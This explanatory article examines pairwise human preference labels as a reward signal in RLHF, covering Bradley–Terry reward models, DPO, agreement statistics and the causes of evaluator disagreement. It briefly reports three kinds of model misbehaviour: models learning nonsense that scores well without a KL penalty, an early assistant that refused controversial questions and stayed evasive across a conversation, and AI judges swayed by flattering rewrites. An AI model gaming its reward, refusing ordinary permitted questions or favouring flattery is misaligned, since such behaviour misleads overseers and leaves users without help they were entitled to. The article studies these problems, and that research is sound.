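# The limits of pairwise human preference judgments as a reward signal in RLHF

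## How human comparisons become a reward number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to score any response, and the developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

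*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's popularity to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons, with no hand-written reward, to train programs that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. The method draws on an older idea that economists call revealed preference, which is that you can work out what people want from what they choose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reported that by 2023 RLHF had become the main way of adapting language models before release, including GPT-4 and Claude.

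### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that has been pretrained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), divides the rest of the process into three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses and the model learns to imitate them. Next, a reward model learns from human comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly.

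Their running example shows how little a comparison contains. A user asks two models whether they know who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a current source. The human evaluator prefers GPT-4's answer. The resulting preference label consists of the prompt, the winning response and the losing response.

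To build the reward model, engineers take a pretrained language model, strip off the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. That number is the scalar reward. Once the reward model works, people can step out of the loop for a while: the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. What the algorithm tries to maximise is

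average reward − τ × KL(trained model, reference model)

The second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a fitted approximation. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models in this stage often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

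### Why two responses and not a mark out of ten

Comparing answers is easier than writing them. Few people could write an ideal answer to a stranger's medical or legal question, but many could choose between two drafts. Readers can also have a preference when a request has no correct answer and they have no standard to judge by. For example, Lambert opens *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, by two different language models, and asks which is better.

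Absolute scores would in principle carry more information than comparisons, since an evaluator could show whether one response is slightly or vastly better than another. But it is hard to get people to use the scale in the same way. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators are often unsure how to put a number on success, that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing, and that scores vary more between evaluators and shift with the order of presentation. A harsh evaluator and a generous one can still give the same label when they compare two responses.

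Some developers have asked evaluators to rate how strongly they prefer one response to another. Evaluators for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But Lambert says almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the strength of the preference usually isn't used.

### Preference data in 2026

Human choice is no longer the only or most prominent source of reward. If a maths problem has a known solution or a program has a test suite, software can check the response and produce what developers call a verifiable reward. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a language model judges the response on each criterion and a formula combines the judgments into one number. *What RL on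 Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training, the work that follows pretraining.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the largest departure from the older pipeline. DeepSeek abandoned the conventional scalar reward model, which it associates with extensive human annotation. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it uses rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about a response before grading it. DeepSeek reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations for these tasks.

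NVIDIA still uses RLHF, but in a narrower role. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a broad stage of training with verifiable rewards, including for software, search and maths, followed by more than ten specialist "teacher" models whose skills the final model learns. The chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF, in which a generative reward model compared responses in pairs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA collected new preference data for the successor and again trained the chat teacher mainly with RLHF. The reward was now the mean of scores on separate rubrics rather than one overall score, so RLHF and rubric-based scoring have started to merge.

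Human comparisons are also used to train automated judges. The RLHF stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses HelpSteer3, a set of human-annotated comparisons, along with votes from the public Arena site and some synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains how such labels train a generative reward model, which receives reward when its ranking and helpfulness scores match the recorded ones. Developers who collect no labels themselves can still depend on labels collected by others. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model, and its developers left instruction-following and agentic prompts out of the RLHF stage because the model could not reliably judge complex constraints.

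*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that production practice is only partly documented, so outsiders can't say with much confidence how typical any of this is. In the published recipes, developers have mostly stopped using preference data for maths and code but still use it for helpfulness, tone and taste, where they have the fewest independent ways to catch a bad label.

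### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model has to turn a heap of wins and losses into numbers. The standard device is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the probability of choosing A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's reward rises further above B's. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses the inverse of this formula, in which the log-odds of choosing A equal A's reward minus B's. If 70% of evaluators choose A, for example, the difference in reward is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

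Training finds the rewards by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label the loss is

−ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

and the reward model's parameters move so as to lower the average over the dataset. Take the 70/30 case again. If the reward model gives A and B the same reward, the average loss is 0.693. A gap of 0.85 lowers it to 0.611. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.727, because the 30% of labels that went to B now count as big mistakes. The minimum sits exactly where the predicted probability equals the observed share. (Where a dataset has only one label per pair, no pair ever shows a 70/30 split, and the reward model has to pick up the proportion from pairs that resemble each other.)

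The predicted probability that evaluators prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves that difference unchanged, since (r(A) + 5) − (r(B) + 5) = r(A) − r(B), so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. It doesn't affect the final training stage either, because it raises the average reward of every possible version of the language model equally. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. If two responses split evaluators 70/30, the gap between their rewards is the same whether both are dreadful or both are excellent.

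The gap between two rewards measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, which can be very different from how much the choice matters. If a typo turns 95% of evaluators against a response, it scores 2.94 points lower than the alternative, but if a wrong drug dose turns away only 60%, the difference is 0.41. Casper and colleagues give an example in which the rewards rank the responses in the wrong order. An evaluator always sees a value of 1 in responses of type A. In type B, she sees a value of 10 40% of the time and otherwise overlooks the merit and sees 0. She therefore chooses A 60% of the time and A gets the higher reward, although B averages 4 even without the merit she overlooks.

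Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Under the objective with the KL penalty, the best possible model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives τ × ln(trained probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, just as the added 5 did. Developers can then put the language model's own probabilities into the loss and train on preference labels directly. The drawback is that the labels cover a fixed set of responses, which is why *Rufus-Air* preferred a reward model that could score whatever the language model was currently writing. DPO can also use labels that don't come from people. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) used it on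 image tasks with labels based on whether the outcome was correct. But when the labels do come from people, DPO relies on every assumption that the Bradley–Terry model makes about how they choose.

### One reward function for everyone

The biggest of those assumptions is that the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who is choosing. It is easy to miss because the formula has no term for the evaluator. Chaudhari and colleagues state that RLHF assumes an underlying human reward function exists and governs the feedback. When one evaluator picks A and another picks B, the standard model attributes the difference to chance, as if the choices were two tosses of the same weighted coin.

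Because each response gets a single number, the scores also predict preferences between responses that no one has compared. Suppose 70% of evaluators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The two gaps of about 0.85 add up to 1.69, so the formula predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. If a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, no three numbers can reproduce the pattern. Lambert traces the use of a single number to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947, which guarantees a utility function for anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms. In his view, almost none of these axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can form cycles when the choice is complex.

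The model can be wrong in detail and still rank responses well enough to improve a chatbot, and most evaluators would presumably agree on a question like the one about the South African president. The assumption matters most when evaluators disagree, so we need a way to measure how often they do.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two evaluators choose the same response. It flatters them, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. In the form that James (2026) sets out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, it is

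kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when evaluators agree as often as they would by chance, 1 when they agree perfectly, and negative when they agree less often than they would by chance. If they choose each of two options equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement rate of 71.4% gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.43.

Chance agreement depends on evaluators' habits as well as the number of options. If two evaluators each click on the left-hand response nine times in ten without reading either response, they will agree on 82% of comparisons (0.9² + 0.1²), but their kappa will be zero. Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James warns that these thresholds are not universally accepted and that kappa must always be interpreted in the context of the task.

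### Three ways to get a 60/40 split

Low agreement can have more than one cause, and an example shows why the cause matters. Suppose a large pool of evaluators compares two answers to a question about a sprained ankle. Answer A is brisk and confident, while Answer B is longer and more cautious. Sixty per cent of the labels go to A.

Perhaps each evaluator leans only slightly toward A and would choose it 60% of the time and B the rest, depending on mood or attention. Apart from that slight lean, the variation in their choices is noise and reflects neither a stable preference nor any fact about the answers.

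A 60–40 split in the labels may also come from raters with strong but opposing preferences. If 60% want a brisk answer and always choose A, while 40% want a cautious one and always choose B, the split reflects disagreement between raters, with no noise in the labels.

The Bradley–Terry model gives both pools the same reward gap between A and B, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The pools also have the same agreement rate. Two evaluators picked at random from either pool choose the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which gives a kappa of 0.04 if A and B are equally common across the whole dataset. Telling the pools apart requires a dataset in which some evaluators answer the same question twice. In the first pool, where each evaluator has a 60% chance of choosing A every time, they repeat their earlier choice 52% of the time. In the second, where 60% of evaluators always choose A and the rest always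 choose B, they repeat it 100% of the time.

In the second pattern, judgments can be consistent but biased. Suppose the 60% who always choose A do so because its confident tone persuades them that the advice is sound, when it is actually wrong. They would choose A again if asked again, so the label would look reliable, and only a check against medical knowledge would expose the problem. Neither kappa nor a repeat question tests validity, which is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure.

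### The complaints against the preference label

Critics argue that preference labels are hard to specify, explain and reproduce. In 2023, Casper and colleagues published the best-known early catalogue of such problems, separating those that better practice could fix from those that would require abandoning RLHF or adding other safeguards. Because the catalogue surveys other people's findings and predates much of the move to rubrics and verifiable rewards, it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for judging how serious each one is today.

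The difficulty of specification starts with the word "better", which the evaluator has to interpret. Written instructions help, but somebody has to choose their wording, and in 2023 Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how that choice affected the labels. The South African example shows the difficulty of explanation. GPT-4's answer had the right name, a caveat and more words than its rival, and the label does not record which of these led the evaluator to prefer it. Casper and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between the richness of feedback and its cost, and they count it among the fundamental limits. A written critique conveys far more than a click, but it costs more to collect and is harder to turn into a reward.

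Early agreement rates, among evaluators or between evaluators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%, which would mean a kappa between 0.26 and 0.54 if the options were balanced. Critics objected less to these rates than to how developers handled the disagreement. The usual methods treated differences between evaluators as noise, so where people's preferences really diverged, the majority's choice became the reward.

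## What "better" means to the person choosing

A preference label doesn't record the standard behind a choice, so developers can try to set that standard in advance with written instructions. Two projects from 2022 published enough about their instructions to show how much they left to the labelers' judgment.

### What developers told evaluators

OpenAI's instructions were more detailed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reprints part of the guidance for its final tests. Evaluators had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task". Truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. But evaluators had to rate the more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful, only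 slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications.

Applying that rule still takes judgment. Suppose one answer about fixing a bicycle brake gives every step but gets one setting wrong, while another is accurate but too short to follow. The evaluator has to decide whether the first is much more helpful, and whether it is slightly less truthful or dangerously so. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", and its instructions ended by telling evaluators to "use your best judgment". All 19 evaluators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear, but two people who both find "much more helpful" clear can still draw the line in different places.

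OpenAI also changed the evaluators' priorities between training and final evaluation. Evaluators put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The final evaluations therefore used a different meaning of "better" from the one the reward model had learned.

Anthropic specified much less. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes asking crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and to choose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful", but largely let them "use their own intuitions" about what helpfulness and harmfulness meant. It hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would do as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. When Anthropic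 looked for its most prolific workers, it found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. It decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by whether they agreed on which reply was better. Crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking on them.

For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the *more harmful* of two replies, so the other reply counted as better. This strongly favours replies that say almost nothing. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable request could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers had arguably done what Anthropic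 asked. But Anthropic turned out to want an assistant that declines unethical requests and explains why, and it hadn't asked them to consider explanations.

Instructions can narrow the standard evaluators apply. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), which describes a crowdsourced dataset, includes guidelines that put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, call for evaluators to research the facts, and forbid them to judge quality by personal beliefs. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), researchers asked evaluators to focus on substance, then had a language model classify the evaluators' written reasons. The reasons mentioned factors close to the dataset's own attributes, such as correctness and completeness, 90.1% of the time, and style only 5.9%. This is encouraging, but evaluators told to judge substance have good reason to cite it even if something else swayed them.

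A more detailed definition of "better" can still be ambiguous. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a paper on training language models with AI feedback, reprints a prompt for an AI judge choosing the more helpful and honest of two responses. Under that prompt, a helpful reply might show empathy if the user is in "a difficult personal situation" and be concise if the matter is practical. What helps does depend on the request, but a user whose father has just died and who needs to close the father's bank account is in both situations, and the judge has to decide which criterion to apply.

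### One word, several criteria

Psychologists who design questionnaires have long worried that different people read the same question differently. They call what they want to measure the construct, and the question they use to measure it the indicator. *Measurement invariance* holds when the indicator works the same way for everyone. When it fails, identical answers from two people can mean different things, and an average over them can be misleading.

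Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that when people label preferences, "helpful" may mean informative to one evaluator, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. All three may hold firm, genuine preferences about different things.

Suppose a user has failed a driving test for the third time, and three evaluators rank three responses. Response A lists the faults that examiners most often record. Response B sympathises and suggests rebooking soon. Response C curtly tells the user to book a lesson on the faults marked on the test sheet. The evaluator who wants information ranks them A, C, B. The one who wants support ranks them B, A, C, putting C last because it is so curt. The one who wants something to act on ranks them C, B, A. In pairwise comparisons, each response beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses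 to the other by the same margin. The best Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives all three the same reward, as it would if the evaluators had no preferences.

As with the sprained ankle, asking again won't reveal the problem, because each of these evaluators would repeat every choice. Any two of them agree on only one comparison in three, which is the same pattern a clash of values would produce. Yet if the developer had defined "helpful" as "gives the user the most information", all three might have chosen A.

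Repeating a question tests whether a person applies a criterion consistently, but doesn't identify the criterion, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other methods. Researchers can interview evaluators about how they understood the question. They can use factor analysis to check whether ratings of several qualities correlate in the same way in different groups. They can also look for differential item functioning, where people from different groups answer a question differently even though they are alike on the underlying trait.

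The right remedy depends on why evaluators disagree. A developer might personalise the model if evaluators value different things, but Ghafouri and colleagues say the developer should fix the question if evaluators have only read the word differently. Their experiments count inconsistent answers, so they don't show how common this misreading is in preference data.

### Scores and comparisons

The form of the question can change which qualities an evaluator attends to, even when the wording stays the same. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this by collecting feedback on the same responses in two forms. In one, evaluators scored each response separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw a pair and chose the first, the second or "equal". The researchers then turned the scores into choices, so a 5 against a 4 counts as a preference for the first response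 and two 5s count as "equal".

The two forms gave different answers for 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of the about 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. (The paper's introduction swaps these two percentages, but its tables make clear which is which.) The headline claim that about 60% of feedback is contradictory needs some qualification, because most of the mismatches involve an answer of "equal".

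| | Human evaluators | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both forms | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one form, a winner in the other | about 45% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

True reversals are therefore much rarer than the headline suggests, but not negligible. When scores and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Random choices would differ 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from closely matched pairs. Where people's scores and comparisons agreed on a winner, the average gap between the two scores was 1.58 points, compared with 1.28 where they disagreed.

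Some reversals in the human figures may reflect different evaluators rather than different formats, because thirteen people gave the scores and thirteen others made the comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both jobs, which avoids this problem, but the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its choice flipped, which inflates the number of ties. In a smaller check, GPT-4's scores and comparisons disagreed 50% of the time.

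The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* reports that people gave denser responses higher scores when rating them individually but preferred accurate ones when comparing pairs. The paper's main worked example points the other way. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question around the word "peeling", following a long list of rules, and neither response contained a blank. The first was plain, and the second told a story about two people and an orange. Two of the three evaluators who compared them chose the story, and one of those two called the other response boring. The evaluators who scored the responses separately gave the story 2 and the plain response 4, and they complained at length about the broken rules. The researchers also found that preferred and rejected responses had the same average length. This evidence is too weak to support a general rule about density. The example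 does make a narrower explanation plausible, which is that people check a single response against the task but look for differences when they compare two.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the difference carried over to trained systems. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from a small language model, Alpaca-7B, and evaluators judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. That last gap is tiny, but the reversal was clear in a test with another reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, where the score-trained system led by 5.7 points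 under scoring and trailed by 3.4 under comparison. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement.

To rule out differences between people, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data both ways at different times. The students rated "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined. The same student gave the same answer in both forms 60% of the time and chose opposite winners about 12% of the time, close to the 14% in the earlier study. Two different students who both judged by comparison gave the same answer 59% of the time and chose opposite winners about 19% of the time. Changing the form of the question reduced exact agreement about as much as changing the person did, but produced fewer reversals.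 Since nobody answered twice in the *same* form, some of the 12% may be ordinary inconsistency.

Agreement between students was similar for comparisons (kappa 0.40) and for choices inferred from scores (0.38), which weakens a standard argument for using comparisons, that scores vary more from person to person. The items that produced strong disagreement in each form overlapped by only about 25%, so an item can look contentious because of how a developer asked about it.

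The comparison format looks worse with AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. Across four open models, this changed the winner about 35% of the time when judges compared the responses and 9% when they scored each one separately. In another test, judges had to assess only formatting, and both responses followed all the formatting instructions. Separate scores tied for 85% to 93% of the pairs, but judges comparing the two responses called a tie for only 2% to 7%, even though they had that option. The study tested no people, and scores that tie so often could miss small differences that matter. Still, when two responses are equal on the developer's stated criterion, a judge who picks a winner has to use an unstated one.

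### What the evaluator thinks the model can do

Evaluators may also rely on guesses about the system they are helping to train. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that can take a quick route along a cliff edge or go the long way round. The cliff route is better for a perfect driver but terrible for a clumsy one, so the right choice depends on how well the car will drive after training. An evaluator choosing between two clips has to make an assumption about how well that will be.

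They put the assumption into the preference formula. In their model,

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α × (V(A) − V(B)))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and α sets how consistently the evaluator follows the difference in value. V adds up how good the actions in a clip are, judged by what would follow if the driver the evaluator *imagines* were at the wheel. (A standard alternative assumes a perfect driver.) Two evaluators with identical goals can then give opposite labels because they picture different drivers. The researchers also prove that, in a simplified setting with noiseless choices, the harm from a mistaken belief has a ceiling. If the evaluator misjudges the value of an action by at most δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ between 0 and 1 is the weight given to future rewards. When the distant future counts heavily, γ is near 1 and the ceiling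 is high.

In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, an agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and simulated evaluators held correct or incorrect beliefs about that fraction. Correct beliefs gave the highest average return at three of the four fractions tested. When the agent never moved at random, correct beliefs gave an average return of 7.92, while believing it moved at random 10% of the time gave 3.49. When it moved at random half the time, correct beliefs gave −7.36, while believing it never did gave −8.45.

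Dandekar and colleagues then showed one group of participants a simulated car driving well and another group the car drifting and crashing. A third group saw neither video. All participants then chose between pairs of legal driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. After filtering for attention, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash leaned more toward caution than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. This is modest evidence, and it concerns driving clips, not text. Evaluators have less to guess about when they judge a finished paragraph than when they judge a car on a cliff road. The closest parallel is probably a model working through a long task. An evaluator choosing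 between an ambitious first step and a safe one has to guess whether the model can finish what it starts. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators representative samples of the system's current behaviour before they choose.

### Recognising quality without defining it

A natural defence of leaving "better" vague is that developers collect human choices because they can't define a good answer. If they could, they would write the definition into a program. In 2022, Anthropic said it expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". For example, most readers can tell a funny limerick from a flat one without a theory of humour, but a flat one that scans correctly would probably score well on a checklist.

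There is evidence that training on answers to a loosely specified question can produce gains that independent tests detect. The reward models that Anthropic trained on its crowdworkers' intuitions did far better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and RLHF improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Crowdworkers also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because it only shows that the model satisfied the kind of people whose intuitions had trained it. Anthropic itself urged caution about the figure.

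Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard approach works reasonably well under three conditions: evaluators share an understanding of what they are judging, their attitudes are stable, and the interface doesn't distort their answers. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. The limerick does, if evaluators share a sense of humour. Questions about political neutrality, controversial advice or emotional support often won't meet them.

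People also sometimes can't see the quality in question. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared how lay and trained evaluators judged emotional-support responses from chatbots, including whether the responses showed endorsement, such as by signalling moral approval. A majority of lay evaluators caught only 60% of the cases of endorsement that both trained evaluators had marked, even though the researchers had explicitly asked them to look for it. Chatbot personas that differed in endorsement still got broadly similar ratings for helpfulness and desirability. The lay evaluators may have been right to find the responses helpful, since endorsement may sometimes be what a person needs. But a developer worried about chatbots approving of whatever users tell them would learn little from asking which response was more helpful.

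So the reply is strongest for things people easily notice and agree about, such as humour, fluency and obviously botched answers. Even there, without a stated criterion, nobody can check whether an evaluator who chose the evasive answer made a mistake. It also becomes hard to change which qualities take priority. OpenAI's training labels put helpfulness first, and if A won on that basis, a developer can't tell from the label whether A would have won with truthfulness first. A developer who later wants that ordering has to collect new judgments, or at least judge the old responses on each quality separately.

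## Why evaluators disagree with one another

Two people who follow the same instructions and read the same two responses often pick different winners. In most published figures, they disagree on a quarter to a third of comparisons when the only options are A and B. When they disagree because one wanted a short answer and the other a long one, both labels are worth keeping, but a label from someone who missed a factual mistake is not.

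### How often evaluators agree

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the evaluators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who did not take the screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other about 77% of the time. Anthropic reported the same year that its crowdworkers agreed with its own researchers only about 63% of the time.

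Later measurements cover more kinds of output. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual labels behind two datasets of chatbot responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only aggregated labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' comparisons of long research reports. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) covers transcripts of customer-service agents, and *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers role-played replies in awkward social situations.

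| Source | Evaluators | Answer options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Contractors | Ranking of several responses | 73% and 77% |
| Anthropic (2022) | Crowdworkers against researchers | Choice between two replies | 63% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four per pair | A or B, slightly or much better, or a tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Three to five per pair | Separate scores from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
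| Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) | Graduate students | A, B or equal | 59%, kappa 0.40 |
| Lv and colleagues | Three experts per pair | A or B | 71.4%, kappa 0.41 |
| Chang and colleagues | Three engineers or researchers per pair | A or B on a named criterion | 67.6%, kappa 0.35 |
| Wang and colleagues | At least three trained evaluators per pair | A, B, both good or both poor | All three agree on 39.2% |

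Most of these rows are not comparable. Agreement percentages fall as the number of options rises, and Anthropic's figure measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers rather than among crowdworkers. The rows for research reports and agent transcripts are the closest match, because both record how often two people made the same forced choice.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 use a different kind of kappa. Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, but the quadratic weighted version counts large mismatches more heavily:

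weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance observed / average squared distance expected by chance)

Weighted kappa here squares the distance between two evaluators' ratings. On MultiPref's five-step scale, slight preferences in opposite directions are two steps apart and add 4 to the total disagreement, while strong opposing preferences are four steps apart and add 16. A weighted kappa of 0.268 therefore can't show that chatbot answers are harder to compare than research reports with an ordinary kappa of 0.41. The two weighted figures also come from different questions, because HelpSteer2's evaluators scored each response separately and the researchers took the difference.

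The 39.2% for social situations looks worst, but it counts only the cases in which all three evaluators agreed. In another 52.5%, two of the three agreed, and in 8.3%, all three gave different answers. Any two evaluators therefore agreed about 57% of the time (39.2% plus a third of 52.5%). Wang and colleagues point out that three people guessing evenly among four options would all agree only 6.25% of the time. But their evaluators didn't use the options evenly, giving 43.6% of votes to B and 39.2% to A. If those shares apply to the same labels, evaluators guessing in those proportions would all agree about 14% of the time, so the real rate is less than three times chance rather than six. The researchers had also removed an evaluator's labels from any batch in which fewer than 75% of those checked passed expert review, so agreement before this filtering may have been lower.

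Evaluators can disagree even when they have similar backgrounds and a clear criterion. Chang and colleagues recruited six people from one company, all software engineers or computer science researchers, and gave them a written definition of the quality to judge. When judging friendliness, they had to consider the agent's manner and ignore whether it solved the problem. Agreement between two evaluators still ranged from 56% to 81%, and kappa from 0.12 to 0.63.

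### Experts comparing research reports

Of the researchers whose studies are in the table, Lv and colleagues, who studied research reports, make the boldest claim about what disagreement means. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, each pair answering the same open-ended question. Three experts, from a group of 16 with at least a master's degree, judged each pair independently. Each expert chose the report they preferred overall, considering its usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question.

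Lv and colleagues deliberately gave the experts pairs of reports that were close in quality, because a model learns little from a comparison with an obvious winner. Human reviewers and a language model first removed reports with evident factual errors, disorganised citations or shallow compilation, and kept the two best for each question. The agreement figures therefore come from choices between two decent reports, and experts would probably agree more often about a random pair.

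Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of response pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among multiple evaluators after correcting for chance, was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). It was higher in law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than in daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Lv and colleagues attribute these differences to how verifiable each subject is.

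That explanation is plausible, but the differences are smaller than they look. If experts chose each side equally often, the kappa of 0.503 for law corresponds to about 75% agreement, and the 0.348 for the arts to about 67%. Experts comparing legal reports would therefore still disagree about a quarter of the time, only about eight percentage points less often than experts comparing reports on the arts. Even when every line of a report on regulation can be checked, readers may still have to decide whether breadth matters more than depth.

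### Does human agreement set a ceiling?

Lv and colleagues argue that 71.4% is a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their best model, which writes grading criteria for each question, identified the preferred report in 65.7% of test pairs. They conclude that it had closed most of the gap to that bound and that its remaining errors came largely from ambiguous pairs.

This doesn't follow, because 71.4% measures how often two experts agree, while the test compares the model with the majority vote of three experts. A majority vote is usually easier to predict than one expert's judgment.

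Suppose that in every pair, 82.7% of experts would favour the same report. Two experts would then agree 71.4% of the time (0.827² + 0.173²). A model that always picked the report most experts favour would match the majority of a three-expert panel 92% of the time.

Now suppose that all experts agree on 42.8% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 57.2%. Two experts again agree 71.4% of the time, but now no model can predict the coin tosses, so the best possible score is also 71.4%.

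If experts vote independently, these two cases are the extremes, so the figure that Lv and colleagues call an upper bound is the lowest value the ceiling could have. The true ceiling could be as high as 92%. Votes from panels of three can't show where it lies, because both cases produce unanimous votes about 57% of the time. Votes from panels of ten could, because the first case would give splits near eight to two on most pairs, while the second would give a mixture of ten-to-nothing and roughly even splits.

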